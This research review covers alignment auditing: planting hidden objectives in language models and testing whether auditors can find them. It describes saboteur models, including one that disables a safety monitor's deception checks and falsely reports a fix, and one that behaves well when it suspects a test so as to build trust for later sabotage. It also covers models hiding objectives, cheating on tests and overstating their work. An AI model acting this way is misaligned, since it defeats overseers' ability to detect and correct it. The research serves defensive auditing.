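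If a fitted utility describes what a model is trying to bring about, a chance to achieve a preferred outcome might make the model work harder. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models. They first used Mazeika and colleagues' method to fit utilities for outcomes such as saving people of various nationalities or adopting a certain policy. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices that were not used to fit them, so by that standard the preferences were coherent.

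The researchers then asked each model to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. One version of the prompt used an outcome that the model had ranked in the top third, and the other used one from the bottom third. Three language models that couldn't see the promised outcome judged which text was better.

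To check that the judges could detect a difference in quality, Zhou and Ackerman also changed the prompt in other ways:

| First prompt | Second prompt | First text judged better |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to do its best | No such urging | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Win funds a harmful cause | No cause mentioned | 40.5% |

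The first result is indistinguishable from 50%. It didn't improve when the two outcomes were further apart in utility, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better writing than a competition with nothing at stake. Letting the models reason before writing the essays didn't help either. Urging them to do better did improve the texts, so they weren't already doing their best.

The models wrote worse texts for harmful causes, so they did respond to some of the promised consequences. But training to avoid helping with harm could explain this even if the models have no general tendency to work for outcomes they prefer.

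Zhou and Ackerman conclude that an apparently misaligned preference isn't necessarily a safety concern. That is too reassuring if it means preferences don't affect conduct, because writing better is only one way to act on a preference. A person may vote for a policy but not write a better essay when a sponsor promises to fund that policy. Zhou and Ackerman cite a related experiment by Slama and colleagues (2026), in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, models also chose tasks according to their preferences, but the experiment didn't measure whether they worked harder on the tasks they liked.

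Preferences measured in one setting can also fail to predict choices in another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates models' preferences from direct questions, uses them to predict choices in games, and compares the predictions with the models' actual choices. It looks only at the final round of each game, when there are no later moves to plan for, so poor planning can't explain a mismatch. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own monetary payoff. For the partner's payoff and the effect on the environment, the error varied by game and model.

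### Trade-offs in medical decisions

In most of these tests, the model chooses between guaranteed outcomes. When outcomes are uncertain, its choice depends on its beliefs as well as its preferences. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured both in medical cases where a model could diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. The cases were stylised, so the "revealed" preferences come from choices that affected no real patients.

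Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed illness and 0.5 for a deferral. If the probability of illness is p, a diagnosis has an expected penalty of 1 − p and ruling the illness out has an expected penalty of 4p. A perfectly consistent decision maker would rule it out when p is below 12.5%, diagnose it when p is above 50%, and defer in between. An observer who sees those two thresholds can calculate the ratios between the penalties. The observer has to know p, though, because a decision maker who overestimates the risk may make the same diagnoses as one who cares more about missed illnesses.

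Yamin and colleagues therefore asked each model separately for its probability in each case. They then fitted the costs with the same kind of formula that inverse reinforcement learning uses for agents that sometimes make mistakes. They also asked the models to state the costs they would use. The table shows how often each set of costs, combined with the model's probabilities, gave the decision the model made. For the last column, the researchers included the true probability in the prompt and fitted the costs again.

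| Model | Costs it stated | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, true probability given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 99.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 98.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 90.6% |

The fitted costs described the decisions better than the stated costs did. The stated costs often made a missed illness worse, relative to a false alarm, than the models' decisions implied. Part of the difference in the table arises because the researchers chose the fitted costs to match these decisions. Some models also deferred in nearly every case of a certain kind, and a very simple rule would predict that as well as the fitted costs do.

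The costs changed when the prompt included a probability, which weakens the apparent evidence of a stable objective in the last column. The models then deferred less, as if the cost of deferring had risen. If the new information had changed only their beliefs, the old costs combined with the true probabilities should have predicted how much their decisions would improve. Those predictions had a weak negative correlation (−0.26) with the actual improvements. The correlation was 0.75 when the predictions used the newly fitted costs.

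Telling a model which costs to use usually moved the costs implied by its decisions in the right direction, but some moved too far, others not far enough, and a few the wrong way. The fitted costs are therefore a useful summary of a model's decisions under one prompt, but anyone using them under another prompt has to measure them again.

### From choices to the training reward

None of these experiments recovers the reward used in training. Yamin and colleagues infer the costs that best explain a set of decisions. Those costs may come from the text the model first learned from, later training with rewards, or the wording of the prompt. Wang and colleagues argue that many of the preferences they found are emergent, meaning that training objectives don't obviously explain them. They acknowledge that they couldn't test where these preferences come from because they had no access to the models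 from before the later training.

The earlier version matters because developers often penalise a language model during reinforcement learning for moving too far from its starting point. If the model reaches the best possible balance between reward and penalty, the probability of an answer y to a prompt x is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

where π₀ is the model before this training, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the earlier model gave answer A 20% of the time and answer B 80%, and the trained model gives each half the time. The odds of A over B have risen from 1/4 to 1, a factor of 4, so A's reward must be higher than B's by β ln 4, or about 1.39β. An observer who saw only the trained model would conclude that it was indifferent between the two answers.

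In principle, inverse reinforcement learning could recover part of a training reward by comparing the two versions of a model. It would recover only the differences in reward between answers to the same prompt, since adding a constant to the reward for all of them doesn't change which answers the training favors. The formula also assumes a single stage of training that reached its optimum. Real models go through several stages, and preferences from earlier ones can persist, as they did in Brown and Young's small agents. A reward inferred this way might therefore describe the combined effect of those stages without matching the reward function used in any of them.

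## Can auditors find an objective that a model does not disclose?

In most of the experiments in the previous section, researchers asked models to choose, and the models had little reason to hide anything. An alignment audit investigates whether a model has undesired objectives or hidden behaviours, so auditors can't rely on the model's cooperation. They also have no obvious way to check their result. If they find nothing in an ordinary model, the model may be harmless or they may have missed something.

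Researchers test auditing methods on models in which they have planted an objective. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave such a model to four teams and asked them to work out what was wrong with it. The AI company Anthropic explains in its own summary of the study, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), that a known objective provides clear criteria for judging the teams' answers.

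### Planting an objective

Training a model to behave in a certain way is easy, but the CoinRun agent showed that the same behaviour in training can fit several objectives. Marks and colleagues say a model has an objective if its behaviour is consistent with pursuing that objective across many settings, including ones outside its training. They chose the objective of doing whatever reward models rate highly, even when users wouldn't want it. Reward models make mistakes, which a model could exploit if it knew about them.

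They planted this objective in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models, in three steps:

1. They invented 52 mistakes that reward models might make, such as overrating any recipe that contains chocolate. They then had a language model write articles, memos and chat logs that treated these mistakes as real, and trained Claude on them.
2. They trained Claude to exploit 47 of the mistakes, first with examples and then by reinforcement learning with a simulated reward model that made those mistakes.
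3. They trained it to keep quiet about this. One of the invented mistakes was that reward models give very low scores to answers that admit to being influenced by such flaws.

The five remaining mistakes tested whether Claude had learned more than 47 separate habits. If it had learned only those habits, it would have had no reason to exploit the other five, but it exploited them much more often after the second step than before it. Marks and colleagues also showed it several news articles, one of which reported a newly discovered mistake, such as favoring blocks of code. When they asked about a different article, Claude sometimes put a pointless block of code in its answer. It acted on the reported preferences more often when the article attributed them to reward models than when it attributed them to, say, mathematicians. Versions that had never read the invented documents exploited the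 mistakes far less.

### Four teams and one model

The teams knew nothing about how the model had been trained and had about a day to look for anything worrying. They then had to explain the model's odd habit of ending poems with a stanza about the poem itself, and list other behaviours with the same cause. This habit was one of the five that training had never rewarded, so the training data contained no examples of it. To succeed, a team had to attribute the habit to the mistakes of reward models and list more than 90% of the 52 behaviours.

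Three teams received the model's weights (its internal parameters) and samples of its training data, including 4.5 million pieces of text, of which one in 10,000 came from the invented documents. The fourth team could only prompt the model. The table shows how long each team took to discover that the model contained information about the invented mistakes.

| Team | Access | What led to the answer | Hours | Total researcher-hours |
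|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and data | An internal feature | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and data | Forced openings and internal features | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, but no feature tools | Forced openings and a keyword search | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Prompts only | Did not find it | 14+ | 70+ |

Teams 1 and 2 used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into "features", each of which tends to respond to a recognisable topic. A member of team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked at which features became active. One of these features responded most strongly to the documents about reward models' mistakes.

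Team 3 wrote the first words of the model's answer and let the model continue. One opening resembled a private note in which the model reminded itself what not to mention. In hundreds of continuations, the team noticed references to reward models and to an Oxford study, which the invented documents had named as the source of the list. Searching for those terms would have led straight to the documents, but the team had found them slightly earlier by searching for a fictional person's name. That search worked because the language model that wrote the documents kept reusing the same few names. Marks and colleagues don't think this shortcut affected the result.

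Team 4 came close when it asked the model to rate its own sycophancy and got an average answer of 8.5 out of 10. But it identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours and never found their cause. Without the training data, it couldn't rule out that somebody had trained the model directly to have each odd habit. Anyone who knew to ask about the Oxford study by name could have found the answer, because the model would then list all 52 mistakes.

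The result suggests that access to training data matters, but four teams are too few to show how much. The teams differed in size and experience, and only team 4 was made up of people from outside Anthropic. The training data also contained a written explanation of the model's behaviour, which auditors can't expect to find if an objective emerges by accident.

Team 1's quick success may not have depended on looking inside the model. Anthropic describes a follow-up in which researchers searched the training data for texts similar in meaning to the sentence about concerning behaviours and found the same documents without using the model. The feature might therefore have activated because of the sentence's topic, regardless of the model's objective.

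The model's omelette recipe, which included chocolate, gives stronger evidence for the feature tools. When the researchers searched the data for similar texts, they found only other recipes. But while the model was writing the recipe, features about reward models' mistakes were active alongside features about cooking. The researchers switched the features about mistakes on and off and established that these features caused the model to add the chocolate.

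### Auditing 56 models

A team of people can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model as the investigator and gives it 56 models to examine, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. One model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, another encourages users to become emotionally attached to it, and another invents references on AI safety. Some of these behaviours are habits rather than objectives, so an investigator can succeed without finding a goal.

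The researchers made four versions of each behaviour by combining two methods of teaching it with two methods of discouraging confessions. They taught the behaviour through either example conversations or documents that described the model as having it. To discourage confessions, they trained the model on evasive answers, and in the stronger method they also penalised confessions. Sheshadri and colleagues report that, before being trained not to confess, models taught through documents confessed in about 51% of tests and those taught through conversations in about 9%. The stronger method reduced these figures to about 2% and 1%.

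The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, can always chat with the model it is examining. At the end it makes ten guesses, and another language model decides whether any of them is right. The table shows how often the investigator succeeded with some of the additional tools.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with automatic prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing as the user, with automatic prompts | 53.2% |
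| Forced openings, with automatic prompts | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are "black-box" methods, which use only the model's input and output text. In one, text completion, the model continues a piece of text outside the usual conversation format. In another, it writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. This second method exposed a model that gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When the model wrote as the user, it wrote messages from people who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the investigator then compared how it treated such users with how it treated others. With this tool, the investigator identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

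These methods helped only when another language model wrote a varied set of prompts for them. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, its success rate was 34.5–35.0%, no better than with chat alone. The investigator never used text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available.

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the investigator, by having a language model judge whether the tool's output revealed the planted behaviour. Some tools that did well in this test didn't help the investigator, and they call this a "tool-to-agent gap". The investigator could underuse a tool or be misled by it. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on them. It also missed the significance of good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing in the expected test results. The feature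 tool's output pointed to the formats used in programming competitions, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and never checked for this kind of cheating.

The investigator's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Its average success rate across tools was 51.3% on models that were taught through documents and had the weaker training against confessions, but 22.2% on models that were taught through conversations and had the stronger training. On the second group, nine of the 12 additional tools made the investigator less successful, and the best raised its success rate by only 2.1 percentage points. Tools that inspect or alter a model's internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the first group, but did more harm than good on models with the stronger training.

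Nobody knows which of these groups a model that acquired a hidden objective naturally would resemble. The model in the four-team game had learned about its behaviours from documents, so it may have been one of the easier kind to audit. All 56 models may also be easier to audit than one whose objective developed gradually, because the researchers planted each behaviour with brief, narrow training.

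### Does the planted behaviour show?

The success rates are meaningful only if the models behave as documented. Sheshadri and colleagues found that all 56 showed their documented behaviour more often than the original model, Llama 3.3 70B. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, applied a stricter standard to 13 models from a smaller set that the AuditBench researchers had made from Qwen3-14B. Each model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it, and the 95% confidence interval for its increase over the original Qwen3-14B had to lie entirely above 20 percentage points.

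Only seven of the 13 models passed. The six that failed included the models meant to flatter users, defer to them and favour Russia. A model could have the behaviour and still fail, for instance if the original model already flattered people nearly as much or if the prompts didn't trigger the behaviour well. But if a behaviour hardly ever appears, an investigator may examine the model properly and still not report it. The larger Llama models, which produced the success rates above, might do better or worse on the same check.

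### Three saboteurs

In January 2026, Anthropic tested a lighter version of the audit it performs before releasing a model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which used five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, two benign and three trained to sabotage work at Anthropic. To make the saboteurs, the researchers instructed a model to sabotage the company, recorded what it did, and trained the three versions on these records with the instructions removed.

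Petri, the automated auditor, produced about 2,100 transcripts of conversations and coding tasks. A researcher who normally carries out these audits then had two hours to classify the five models and got all of them right. He was more than 97% sure that the saboteurs were trying to harm the company and gave the benign models less than a 50% chance of being saboteurs.

Petri's summary report and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had flagged sabotage by the other two in individual transcripts, but this evidence didn't stand out when it combined thousands of them, because the benign models also misbehaved occasionally. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. The benign models behaved worse than Anthropic's released version of Sonnet 4.5, and Treutlein and colleagues note that Petri would have caught all three saboteurs by comparing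 them with that version.

The saboteurs were "overt", meaning that nobody had trained them to hide what they were doing. In one transcript, a user asks a saboteur to repair a safety monitor that keeps crashing. The saboteur changes the functions that look for signs of deception so that they find nothing, then reports that it has fixed the problem. A single transcript like this is strong evidence. If a saboteur instead wrote code only slightly worse than it could, each example would look like an honest mistake, and an auditor would have to compare its average performance across many tasks. Treutlein and colleagues haven't seen their automated auditors do this effectively.

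The saboteurs also sabotaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them. And he knew he was looking for saboteurs, whereas in a real audit he would have to consider many other possible problems.

An automated auditor's average scores can also depend heavily on its instructions. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to score coding agents from 1 to 10 on cheating at impossible tasks. When they gave the auditor a real codebase as inspiration for its scenarios, the average score for one combination of auditor and agent fell from 4.8 to 1.3. When they gave it records of the agent's behaviour on a related benchmark, the average for another combination rose from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of this kind of increase remained when the auditor saw only a short summary of the benchmark. The agents hadn't changed, so a low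 score may mean only that the auditor failed to create a tempting situation.

### Training a model to report its objective

Auditors would have much less to do if they could ask a model about its objectives and trust the answer. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tried to train this kind of honesty using examples unrelated to hidden objectives. They wrote 385 school-level questions and trained GPT-4.1 on two short conversations about each. In one, the model answers correctly and then confirms that its answer was true, and in the other, it answers falsely and admits this when the user asks.

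They then gave the model longer tasks with a second objective and told it to keep that objective confidential. For example, it had to book flights for conference visitors but use only American Airlines, even though this was far more expensive. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model whether it had a hidden objective and what it was.

The researchers measured detection with the F1 score, which is high only if questioning exposes most of the models with a hidden objective and rarely produces false confessions. The retrained model averaged 0.98 out of 1, while the original GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden objective and scored 0. Depending on the task, the retrained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the objective's details. In three of the four tasks, it revealed just as much when the researchers gave it an innocent objective to use as a cover story.

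The training worked only if the model learned to give the false answers as well as admit to them. When Li and colleagues put the false answers into the conversation and trained the model only on the admissions, it did not reveal any details of its objectives. The full training also made the model less likely to follow the developer's instructions when a user's request conflicted with them, from 72% of the time to 61%. Some of its confessions may therefore reflect a greater willingness to ignore the instruction to keep a secret, though Li and colleagues doubt that this is the main reason.

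The retrained model was just as likely as before to carry out the secret objective. It also confessed to objectives it had failed to achieve, because it was reporting what the instructions had told it to do. The experiment's main limitation is that the objective was written in text the model could read. An objective acquired in training may not be written down anywhere, and the model might pursue it without being able to describe it. There is some evidence that models can describe what they have learned from examples. The AuditBench models taught only through conversations did confess before the researchers trained them not to, but in only 9% of tests.

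### Comparing models from the inside

Another approach is to look for something inside a model that similar models don't have. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, first build a shared dictionary of features from four reference models. To examine a new model, they run it on the same text and predict its internal activity from the features active in the reference models. If h is the new model's activity, z is the list of active shared features and D is the best linear rule for converting one into the other, the part left unexplained is

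r = h − Dz

They then build a second dictionary from r alone. This dictionary should mostly lack common features, such as those for grammar or polite phrases, which makes anything specific to the new model easier to see.

To test the method, Wu and Che trained versions of Mistral and Qwen to promote a fictional dessert brand, defend Ptolemy's theory of planetary motion or argue for belief in the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They ranked the features in the second dictionary by how much more active they were when the model was pursuing its planted objective than in ordinary answers. A feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs. By comparison, the best such feature on Mistral ranked 12th with an ordinary sparse autoencoder and ninth with a method that compares two models at a time. When Wu and Che suppressed the six highest-ranked features, the models stopped pursuing their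 planted objectives, though their answers sometimes became generic.

This task was easier than a blind audit because the researchers already knew which prompts brought out the planted objective. They ranked the features by comparing answers that showed the objective with answers that didn't. The method also requires access to the model's internal activity. It can't reveal an objective that all the reference models share, because that objective would not stand out in the shared dictionary.

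### Attributing a motive after an incident

Investigators sometimes have to infer an objective after something goes wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR examined the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and reported in August that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. About 1,200 of the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, which left a long record.

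Nobody had planted an objective in these agents, so METR had no known answer to check its conclusion against. METR also didn't establish why the agents aimed to understand the scorer. This may have been only a means to a higher score, and MacDermott and colleagues' mouse example shows that it is hard to tell a means from an end by watching behaviour.

### When a model recognises the test

All these audits share a weakness if the model can recognise tests. Suppose model A always behaves well, while model B behaves exactly like A whenever it recognises a test but pursues a different objective in real use. If B recognises every test, it gives the same answers as A, so no number of tests can show the auditor which model they have. An observer who infers rewards from behaviour in a single environment faces the same kind of ambiguity. Here, the auditor would have to observe the model in real use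 to tell A from B.

This argument assumes that B never makes a mistake. If it took one test in 1,000 for real use and misbehaved, 2,100 independent tests would have an 88% chance of catching it at least once. But the tests may not be independent, because they may share some telltale sign. Treutlein and colleagues also point out that a model could sabotage only when it is certain that it is in real use. Even a model that was bad at recognising tests could then pass them all.

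The argument also depends on the model being able to tell tests from real use. Auditors can make this harder by using realistic tasks. They can also watch what the model does in real use, but by then it may already have done harm.

The *International AI Safety Report* noted that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. In Anthropic's trial, an employee demanded that one of the saboteurs release another model without authorisation. The saboteur refused. Its reasoning included the possibility that the situation was a test, and the prospect that refusing might earn it trust that it could use for sabotage later. An auditor who saw only the refusal would have counted it as good behaviour, but the reasoning also included the saboteur's goal of sabotaging Anthropic. By contrast, Slater and colleagues' judges saw few signs that the coding agents had recognised a test, which could mean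 that the agents hadn't recognised it or that they had but didn't mention it. Treutlein and colleagues didn't test whether their saboteurs could recognise an audit reliably enough to avoid being caught.

The argument applies only to auditors who rely on a model's answers. Kane and colleagues used five pairs of small models that resemble A and B to study what else auditors could use. One model in each pair misbehaved only when its instructions said that nobody would review its answers, for example by failing to warn users of obvious dangers. The other model always behaved well. They tried ten prompts on each pair, including forced openings, and collected 100 answers to each prompt. Both models revealed the hidden behaviour at rates too similar to tell them apart.

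The researchers then trained both models on 450 open examples of the bad behaviour, but let training change only 5% of the parameters. In all five pairs, the model with the hidden behaviour picked it up faster, because it only had to start showing the behaviour in more situations, while the other model had to learn it from scratch. The limit on parameters is important because both models learn the behaviour easily if training can change too many, and neither learns it if training can change too few.

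The method also distinguished the seven AuditBench models that had passed the earlier check from the original Qwen3-14B, even though the training examples were only loosely related to the planted behaviours. It also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted, which is that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Training 5% of the adjustable parameters brought out this behaviour 64% as strongly as training all of them. The same limited training had no effect on angry outbursts or recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an extensive search had never found in the model.

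To use this method, an auditor must already suspect a particular behaviour and have examples of it. The auditor can't tell from the result what triggers the behaviour or which objective, if any, it serves. Kane and colleagues also haven't established how often the method would miss a hidden behaviour or wrongly report one.
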